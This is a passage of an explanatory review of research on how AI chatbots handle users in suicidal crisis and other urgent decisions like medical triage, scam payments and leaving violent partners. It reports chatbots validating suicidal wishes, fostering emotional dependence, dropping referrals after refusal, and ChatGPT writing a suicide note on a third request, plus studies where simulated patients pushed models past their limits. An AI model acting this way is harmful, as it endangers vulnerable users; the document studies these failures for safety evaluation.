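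The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, created six simulated users: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. A language model played each of them in 20-turn conversations through the products' public interfaces. On Character.AI, it talked to three characters, a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. The researchers ran ten conversations for every combination of user, stage and chatbot, 960 in total.

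Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judged whether each reply matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. It also flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including playing down the risk, taking the place of human contact and encouraging the user to act.

| Product | Crisis fully recognised at ideation | Crisis fully recognised at planning | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
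|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |

Replika had five or more flags in 76.7% of its conversations. Grok's results are the clearest evidence that recognising a crisis doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok fully recognised every crisis at ideation, yet 65% of those conversations had five or more flags, as did all of its conversations at planning. Claude recognised planning only slightly more often than Grok but produced far fewer harmful replies.

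Referrals followed a different pattern from recognition. The companion apps referred the user to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations at ideation and 17.9% at planning, so they referred more often at planning, where Character.AI's recognition was worse. The general chatbots did so in 82.9% at ideation and 96.7% at planning. These rates include Grok, which in one conversation gave the girl two crisis lines in the same reply that treated her wish to vanish as understandable.

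One planning-stage conversation closely resembles the end of Dana's. The widow told Replika that she was about to act, and it answered with a warm good night and an offer to talk whenever she needed someone. The judge still scored the conversation as a partial recognition because Replika had expressed general concern elsewhere, which shows how an average over 20 turns can hide a failure in the most important reply.

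The drop in recognition at the planning stage may be partly due to the scoring. A conversation could not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one statement about planning or acting, and such statements were more common there. The six experts who helped validate the study rated the category definitions, not the judge's decisions. The study also can't show why the companion apps did worse, because their instructions, training and design all differ from those of the general chatbots.

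### What 20,000 real sessions contained

Simulated users disclose what researchers have told them to disclose. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real sessions between Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can offer crisis resources in its replies, while a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with resources if it detects risk. To find failures, the researchers went through three steps:

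1. A language model acting as a judge read every session four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury.
2. The researchers set aside the 456 flagged sessions that the classifier had already detected.
3. Clinicians read the rest, confirmed a real risk in 80, and checked whether Ash had offered crisis resources in its replies.

It had done so in 77 of the 80. The other three all involved self-injury without intent to die. One user had written an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. Another had agreed to contact someone but received no hotline number until two sessions later. The third said afterwards that talking to Ash had made the urge go away, and had received crisis resources a week earlier.

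Most of the 20,000 sessions contained no crisis in which Ash could fail, so three failures across all of them doesn't show how often it fails when there is one. Among the 80 real cases that the classifier had missed, three failures make a rate of 3.75%. The method also couldn't find failures that the judge had overlooked.

To check for those, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen sessions without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six real cases, all of which the judge had flagged. The judge had also flagged five sessions that contained no such risk, so its positive predictive value was 6 ÷ 11, or 54.5%. An accurate detector would be expected to have a similar value when one session in 100 is a real case. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six real cases.

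### How much can six cases show?

The judge caught all six real cases, but six is too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely. A judge that caught only 80% of real cases would still catch all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54.1% to 100%. The same method gives an interval of roughly 23% to 83% for its positive predictive value.

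Stamatis and colleagues also calculate that Ash fails to offer resources to someone at risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but about 99% of conversations involve no such risk. Ash's failure rate in real crises matters more to a person in danger, and six successes out of six are compatible with a rate as high as 46%. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 95% of real cases, clinicians would need to find about 59 cases, all caught by the system. At one case in 100, they would have to read about 5,900 sessions.

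The sample also gives some reason to doubt Ash's classifier. If 1% of the 20,000 sessions contained a real risk, about 200 did. Clinicians had already found 80 that the classifier missed, so it may have missed around 40%, though this estimate depends on six cases and could be far off. The conversational model made up for nearly all of the known misses, which is a good reason to have two layers.

Even a perfect result in the audit would show only that crisis resources appeared on the screen, not whether users read them, contacted anyone or were safe the next day. The audit counted the user whose urge passed as a failure because no number appeared, and it would have counted a user as a success if they saw the number, closed the app and remained in danger. Stamatis and colleagues add that a person who mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago may not need a crisis script, so counting hotline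 messages can mark a good reply as a failure.

### Indirect, coded and ambiguous statements

Some people reveal their distress in a request for help with something else. In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they encouraged contact with other people more often than older ones did. But a few still helped with farewell notes, and the newer models were still willing to help with creative writing even when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models "aren't great at detecting that" and still help.

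A request for a story or song about death is weak evidence of a crisis on its own, because many people write about death and few of them are planning to die. A goodbye letter for a fictional character might be worrying only because the character has the same job and the same children as the user. A model has to connect the letter with things the user mentioned earlier, perhaps in a different chat, to notice this. Refusing all such requests would frustrate many writers and could teach users who are in crisis to hide their reasons.

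Recognising coded language depends even more on memory. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they did not mention suicide or self-harm. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A model without access to the earlier explanation would almost certainly have missed the meaning.

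An ambiguous statement may be impossible to interpret correctly from the text alone. "I want to disappear" can express a wish for a quiet weekend or a wish to die, and the person may not be sure which. In Liao and colleagues' study, the 13-year-old girl told Gemini that she wanted to disappear. Gemini reassured her that this was a wish for peace and suggested distractions, but didn't ask about her safety. GPT-5.5 responded better to her first message, in which she wrote that everyone would be better off without her. It addressed both what she meant and how urgent it was by asking whether she felt she might hurt herself that night or mainly wanted everything to stop.

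### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they set out to measure.

| Study | Users | Access | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Messages written by clinicians | API | One to five user messages | Whether the final reply did what a clinician wanted |
| Liao and colleagues | Six simulated people | Public apps | 20 turns | Recognition, harmful behaviour and referral |
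| Transluce | 157 simulated people | API and some apps | About 20 messages on average | 14 kinds of behaviour |
| Cantor and colleagues | 30 fixed questions | API and public apps | One message | Whether the chatbot answered directly |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Real users of Ash | Ash's own app | At least three messages | Whether crisis resources appeared |

The same model can do very well in one study and only moderately in another. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of heavily flagged conversations in the companion study, 10.0% compared with 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DistressBench, Sonnet scored 68.0% and Gemini 68.8%, both below the median of 71.4%. The companion study mainly counted harmful behaviour, while DistressBench mainly counted missing help, so a cautious reply that left out a safety step would do well in the companion study and badly on DistressBench.

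The choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of chatbot. At the planning stage, the companion apps averaged 8.9 harmful flags per conversation with the 26-year-old woman and 29.2 with the widow. All six simulated users spoke in ways that reflect life in Singapore, while the resources on DistressBench's lists are mostly American.

Studies also differ in whether they test a model through its public app or through an API, the connection developers use to build the model into their own software. The API may lack protections that the app adds. Cantor and colleagues found that chatbots gave direct answers to 77.4% of the suicide-related questions through the API and 62.2% in the apps. Transluce, however, reports that apart from banners with crisis resources, models are not generally safer in the apps. These findings can both be true if an app blocks direct answers to alarming questions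 but does little to improve a long conversation in which no single message is alarming.

Longer conversations are probably harder for chatbots, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The average DistressBench score was 74.2% when the user wrote once and 68.5% when the user wrote several times, but the longer conversations may have involved harder situations or stricter checklists. In a separate set of 20 conversations, testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to lead one Google model into harmful replies, and they succeeded in 18. Such failures are therefore possible, but because the testers were trying to cause them, the result can't be used to estimate how often they happen with ordinary users.

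Reply length also affects the scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first on DistressBench with 88.4%, but its typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model. Longer replies have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, and Muse Spark fell to seventh place after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space, but the scoring did not consider whether a user who is logging off would read such a long reply.

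The hardest disagreement is about what counts as a good reply. A chatbot can score well for caution by avoiding every question about suicide. When Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash on the 30 questions that Cantor and colleagues used, Ash directly answered about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. GPT-5 answered all of the lowest-risk questions and none of the highest-risk ones, which suggests it distinguished between them better. But it also answered a third of the questions at the second-highest risk level, where Ash answered none.

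Researchers can reduce the confusion by using one standard throughout. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), for example, grades all its simulated conversations against the same rubric. But experts would still have to agree on the standard. On DistressBench, clinicians gave the same verdict on only 75.1% of the criteria for recognising distress, the lowest agreement for any category. Surprisingly, they agreed slightly less when the user had stated the distress openly. The DistressBench researchers think the clinicians differed over whether a chatbot must say that it has recognised the danger or can show this by acting on it. When the same clinicians rated whether each reply was fit to send, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

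## What do chatbots do after the first referral?

A referral helps only if the person acts on it. Nepal and colleagues note that people often become more reluctant to seek help as their symptoms get worse, a pattern psychologists call help negation. In the invented conversation, when Dana first wrote that she was thinking about killing herself, the chatbot put a crisis line's number near the bottom of its reply. She could easily have answered that she would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

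In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues gave that answer to 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements, five each for passive ideation, active ideation and intent. The researchers ran every opening ten times on every chatbot, for 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in all. The simulated user declined each referral, up to ten times. Once a reply contained no referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

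The chatbots behaved almost identically at first. They gave a referral in the first reply in 2,542 conversations (99.7%), and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. They also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of first replies.

Chatbots differed widely in what they did after a user first refused a referral. The researchers measured persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

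The danger the user described made much less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots kept recommending help through 3.01 refusals after passive ideation (such as wishing not to wake up), 3.30 after active ideation and 4.27 after a statement of intent (such as saying that today was their last day on earth).

Severity had a larger effect on whether a chatbot brought the referral up again after the change of subject. Chatbots did so in 40.0% of conversations that began with passive ideation and 68.4% of those that began with intent. The study's odds ratio of 10.07 compares odds within the same chatbot, and several chatbots returned to the referral almost always or almost never. The ratio therefore does not mean that a renewed referral was ten times as likely.

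### Repeating a number and paying attention

Persistence is a simple count, and it misses a lot. It ends at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that pauses to ask a question gets the same score as one that drops the matter for good. The results for six of the chatbots show how much this can hide:

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Referred again after the subject changed | Asked about safety after the subject changed |
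|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

The referral columns give shares of conversations, and the safety columns give shares of replies. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest persistence, but it always asked about safety after a refusal and usually returned to the referral later. The other three Claude models also asked about safety in at least 90% of their replies after a refusal, while rarely recommending outside help. But these percentages are based on few replies. A chatbot that stopped at once wrote only about 150 replies in this phase, while Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote nearly 1,500.

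Gemini recommended help in almost every reply but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. It could therefore have given the same advice to someone who was calming down and to someone who had just decided to act. Asking again matters because, in the phone surveys of suicidal thinking, a person's stated intent poorly predicted their intent a few hours later.

ChatGPT's default model, which serves its free users, asked about safety after nearly every refusal but almost never after the user changed the subject to castles, so a user could end the questions that way. GPT-5.6 Luna kept asking in nine out of ten replies, which some people would find exhausting and others might need. Nobody has tested which approach keeps more people safe, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

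These uncertainties also affect the study's most worrying result. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. Average persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI pairs. The drop was small in the Gemini pair and in the two Claude pairs, which had started near zero. But Claude Opus 5.5 brought the referral up again after the change of subject in 76.0% of conversations, compared with 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol also did so slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

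The study can't explain the drop. Developers may have trained newer models to repeat hotline numbers less often because users find the repetition cold. Whatever the cause, a newer model isn't necessarily safer after the first reply.

Chatbots that stopped referring sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. For example, when the user declined a referral and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", before asking about safety. The correlation was strong (−0.80), but such statements are hard to classify. The model that coded the replies found them in 35.0% of a shared sample, while three other models found them in 14.5% to 28.0%.

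### What a trained gatekeeper would do

Gatekeeper training teaches people who are not clinicians, such as school staff, to help someone who may be suicidal. In one widely known programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, the gatekeeper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and connects them to it. The aim is to bring in somebody else, so a gatekeeper who became the person's only confidant would have failed.

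Chatbots usually ask the question in some form and often give out phone numbers, but they rarely try to persuade. A large part of persuasion is finding out what keeps the person from seeking help and working on that obstacle with them. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what the obstacle was. About half of the 8,818 came from the three most persistent chatbots, which mostly repeated themselves, but the others did little better. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

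Some chatbots guessed, rather than asked, what was keeping the user from seeking help. For instance, they assured the user that a crisis line was free and confidential. That addresses worries about cost or privacy, but it doesn't help someone who is afraid the police will come, and it might even sound evasive to them.

Suppose Dana tells the chatbot she doesn't want to call anyone. A gatekeeper would ask what puts her off. If she says she can't face explaining herself to a stranger, the gatekeeper might suggest a text line or her sister instead. The gatekeeper could help her write two sentences to her sister, ask her to send them while they are still talking, and then check that she did. If she refused that too, the gatekeeper would look for a smaller step and ask again whether she was in danger tonight.

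A chatbot could do most of this in writing. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied what happens when a chatbot refuses a request, suggested something similar. If the user says they haven't called anyone, the chatbot could suggest pausing the conversation to call now.

The persistence score could penalise a chatbot for asking about obstacles. A reply that only asked Dana what made calling so hard might contain no referral, and the count would then end at zero. The simulated user also couldn't answer such a question, because the next scripted line was another refusal or the request to change the subject. The study therefore shows that chatbots rarely ask about obstacles, but it doesn't show whether asking would have worked. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour.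 Asking about obstacles is sensible to try, but it hasn't yet been tested in chatbots.

### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on?

A user who refuses a referral puts one kind of pressure on a chatbot, and a long conversation can add others. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safety is harder to maintain over a whole conversation than in a single reply.

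In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots gradually give up their limits while trying to comfort someone. They created 50 simulated patients with conditions such as panic disorder, depression and addiction, and had each one talk to three models (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) for up to 20 turns. In one set of conversations, the patients followed a fixed plan that moved slowly from everyday worries to demands the chatbot should not meet. In another, they adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. A conversation ended as soon as the model crossed a line, for example by promising that everything would be fine, taking on a therapist's role, or agreeing to be the patient's main support.

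One patient was a 29-year-old man who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system. He asked for a sponsor who would tell nobody. Gemini agreed to nightly check-ins and assured him of confidentiality, taking the place of the people it should have helped him contact.

With the fixed plan, the models breached a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, and the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average. With adaptive patients, the rate was almost the same, at 88%, but the first breach came at turn 4.64 on average. Promises of certainty made up about half of the breaches in both sets. Statements that condoned self-harm were much rarer.

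These numbers could have occurred even if the models' limits never weakened. A model with a constant 10% chance of crossing a line in each reply would do so in about 88% of 20-turn conversations, and its first breach would come at about turn seven on average. The observed average with the fixed plan was later, which suggests that the risk rose as the conversation went on. But the patients' demands rose too, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. It does show that a patient who keeps pushing will usually get such a promise. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, and the three models tested are now old.

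Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, up to 200 turns in. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify which ones expressed suicidal thoughts. The models' scores, which combined sensitivity with positive predictive value, fell as the preceding conversation lengthened. The clinicians' average score was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns.

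Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. Scores fell most when the earlier text was adversarial. Repeating the instructions reversed most of the drop in therapy conversations but much less of it after adversarial text. However, all the models had been told to look for suicidal thoughts, whereas a chatbot helping Dana with an email has to notice them unprompted.

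### When the signs come one at a time

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether chatbots notice signs of risk unprompted. They worked with three community mental health workers in London to write a 21-turn conversation about ordinary matters, such as replying to a friend and cooking with whatever was in the kitchen. Depending on the version, the user also gave five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user hinted at poor sleep, little appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people. None of the hints explicitly described a crisis, but together they were reason for concern.

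The researchers either put all five hints in the last message or spread them over the conversation, one every five turns. They then compared the model's last reply with what the support workers expected, which ranged from gently suggesting that the user seek support to setting the task aside and dealing with the concern first. The support workers expected almost the same response whether the hints were grouped or spread out.

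Some models' results fell much more than others' when the hints were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 26–41% to 3–6%. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

Conversation length can't explain the gap, since the last reply came after 20 turns in both versions. The models apparently had trouble adding up small signs, or gave the latest request too much weight. The drop also partly reflects a demanding standard. When the hints were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of its last replies, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted.

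The scores may also be low because Peart and colleagues classified only the reply at turn 21. A model that suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 and didn't repeat the advice could score poorly even though the user had received it. A support worker might well have raised the subject again, because a fifth sign is more worrying than a third. But the study can't distinguish a model that missed the signs throughout from one that suggested a doctor once and then dropped the subject, as many chatbots did after a single refusal.

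A smaller experiment supports the main finding. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants the same messages about a growing suicide risk in different forms. Peart and colleagues report that the assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when one prompt contained all the messages, but in only 50.0% when the messages came as a five-turn conversation. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, so part of the difference may come from that instruction. If so, reminding assistants to consider earlier messages could help a lot.

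The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a user can lose sleep, withdraw from other people and become absorbed in the chatbot without ever receiving an obviously unsafe reply. Tests that score only the last message would miss this deterioration.

### Sophie Rottenberg and a referral that led nowhere

Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, which NPR reported in August 2026, show that a referral may achieve little by itself. NPR doesn't name the model version, but the conversations ran from autumn 2024 until about her death in early February 2025, at least a year before the release of the models in the refusal study.

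Rottenberg used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and gave her a list of steps that included seeing a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. When she asked for help with a suicide note, ChatGPT refused twice and wrote it the third time. The safeguard may have failed because she repeated the request, but NPR's account doesn't show how the three requests differed.

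A test that looked only for a referral would have passed ChatGPT's reply to Rottenberg's disclosure. But she already had a therapist, who didn't know she was suicidal, and she was living with her parents, who were giving her a lot of support. She needed a way to tell these people that she was suicidal.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log for NPR, saw shame in it that ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned. She thought Rottenberg's unwillingness to talk to her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why", and that ChatGPT could have helped Rottenberg find the words. The refusal study counted the same omission in thousands of replies. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because it came as so many bullet points.

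Those judgements are inferences made by people who already knew the outcome. According to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, although she thinks Rottenberg might be alive if she had confided in people instead. Better questions might have led Rottenberg to tell someone, or she might have deflected them as she did everyone else's.

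Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins wants companies to work with 988 so that a trained counsellor can join the conversation when a user starts to talk about suicide. This would hand the user over to a person without making them call or start again with a stranger elsewhere. OpenAI's optional alert notifies a trusted contact but doesn't bring a counsellor into the conversation.

### Other deaths, and what the lawsuits allege

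*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports another death. The paper uses chat logs collected from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. One of them, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while still messaging the chatbot, which had no way to send anyone to them. Across all the logs, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, but these figures don't show which model that person was using.

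The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and in 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated it. The 56.4% is far below the 99.7% in the refusal study. Newer models probably account for some of the gap, but the conversations also differed. Real users disclosed such thoughts in the middle of long conversations, often with a chatbot that had been agreeing with their delusions, whereas the simulated users stated them plainly in the first message. The logs also came from people who had already come to harm, so the 56.4% can't be generalized to all chatbot users.

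Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but other families have. Peart and colleagues list US lawsuits which allege that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI reinforced delusions, encouraged emotional dependence or contributed to users' deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers. These settlements neither confirm nor refute the families' accounts, because they end the cases without a court deciding what the chatbots caused.

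California and New York require companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but neither law specifies what the chatbot should do when the user declines the referral. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers find a duty to respond to explicit statements easier to meet because they can write the response into a policy, test it and defend it later.

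## Which other decisions leave little time to correct a mistake?

The duties in California and New York apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. But chatbots also talk to people who are deciding whether treatment for an asthma attack can wait until morning, or who are about to transfer their savings, tell a violent partner that the relationship is over, or stop taking a psychiatric drug. These people may not be suicidal, but each may do something within hours that a better reply the next day can't undo.

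### Medical emergencies that sound manageable

In a medical emergency, waiting is often the most dangerous choice. A severe allergic reaction can kill within minutes, and an untreated stroke can cause more brain damage every hour. Clinicians who triage patients, or sort them by urgency, therefore accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real emergency. When they send someone home, they usually explain which changes mean the person should return at once.

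OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each scenario twice, once with symptoms and history alone and once with findings such as blood tests. They then tested each of the 60 versions in 16 combinations, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether insurance, transport or work made it hard to get care. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

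ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 (51.6%) of its 64 responses to clear emergencies. These responses covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so the figure may not apply to other emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

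The two groups differ in how the danger appears in text. A stroke has well-known signs, but the asthma patient was in danger because he was getting worse and his inhaler had stopped helping. ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in his test results but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In borderline cases, reassurance from other people raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

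The answer format also affects the measured rate of under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the same 60 vignettes without the added variations. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of cases with the original multiple-choice prompt and 50% when they answered freely. But every free answer that counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice resembles a nurse's instructions on when to come back, but it works only if the patient can do the check and still has time to act.

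The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that 51.6% is not a general rate for chatbots. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team could not test it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its responses to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each rate comes from only 50 responses.

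Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared in only four of them, and the other ten produced no banner in any of 160 responses. One patient, a 27-year-old man, had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he also reported normal blood tests, which have no bearing on whether he is safe. It also appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not. In both versions, the written advice to the man was to be seen within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had judged acceptable. But if he had been about to act that night, the banner would have been his quickest route to help.

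### Payments under a scammer's pressure

For someone about to send their savings to a stranger, waiting is usually the safe choice. A genuine payment can normally wait an hour, but money sent to a criminal is hard to get back. UK bank transfers arrive almost immediately, and criminals often move the money on through other accounts. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, reports that in scams where victims authorised the payment themselves, the firms that had sent the money recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund.

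Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, so the loss is less often permanent than it used to be. But Frontier Economics notes that the rules exclude international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A customer who ignores a clear warning through gross negligence can also lose the refund, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

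The pressure is often the best sign in the text. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency was the cue most closely associated with the decision to pay. The time and effort victims had already put in seemed to keep them involved but were less directly connected to the payment. In a chat, a user might mention a deadline, a caller who claims to be from their bank, or an instruction to keep the payment secret.

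These signs may appear in a chatbot conversation before the bank can see them. The PSR's analysis *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that a warning's effect may depend on whether it comes while someone is deciding to buy or when they pay. A user who asks a chatbot whether an offer is real is still deciding whether to buy.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings in a simulated banking app. UK adults handled payments for a kitchen invoice, a second-hand laptop and a tax bill, one of which was fraudulent. Messages about what they could lose reduced the share who fell for the fraud by 18%, but the effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention. A version that warned only about risky payments and added prominent buttons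 to cancel or postpone reduced that share by 81%.

This suggests that people need an easy way to back out more than they need another paragraph of warning. But the design combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much the option to postpone contributed. The participants also had no scammer on the phone telling them which button to press.

A UK bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow it to hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer. For an order received on a Monday, the bank must establish those grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the money until the end of Friday, but no longer than it needs to make enquiries. It must normally tell the customer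 about the delay and the reasons, and it is liable for any interest or charges the delay causes. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK.

The bank can use this time to talk to the customer. The UK financial regulator FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) allows staff to gather information and try to dissuade the customer. Staff interviewed by Frontier Economics called this work "breaking the spell". Firms had warned the regulator that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank.

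There is still little evidence that legally permitted payment delays reduce fraud. Losses to these scams fell by about 21% after October 2024, but Frontier Economics attributes the fall at least partly to the refund rules, which gave firms a financial reason to prevent fraud, and it did not evaluate the delay law. One firm that began holding risky payments reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but it had also added new detection models and warnings. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), in its opinion on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, had rated the government's plan for evaluating the law as weak. Delay is still a sensible precaution because a mistaken hold usually costs little, and the bank has to cover part of that cost.

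### Leaving or confronting a violent partner

When a user describes being beaten by a partner, telling them to leave tonight is sometimes right, for example if the partner is on the way home and has threatened to kill them. But leaving can also provoke the most serious violence. In 2003, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by a partner or former partner in 11 US cities with 343 abused women from the same cities. The risk of being killed was about nine times as high when a woman had separated from a highly controlling partner after living together.

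A common explanation is that violence is one way a controlling partner keeps power over someone. A separation threatens that power, and the partner may respond by stalking, threatening or attacking the person who left. The danger can last for months and return whenever the two have to meet, for example to hand over children or collect belongings. The comparison shows that leaving needs a plan, but it doesn't show that staying is safe. Abusive partners also kill people who stay, and many people who leave eventually escape the violence.

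Domestic violence advocates start by asking what the person thinks will happen if they leave an abusive partner, because the person usually knows the partner's habits and threats best. They also ask about signs of lethal danger, including threats to kill, strangulation, stalking and access to a gun. A plan might cover when the partner will be out, where to go, who will take the children, and which documents and medicines to keep ready. Advocates normally advise against announcing the departure in advance, and they plan for the period after the move too, when the partner may start searching. If an attack is under way or about to begin, they advise getting to safety and calling the emergency services.

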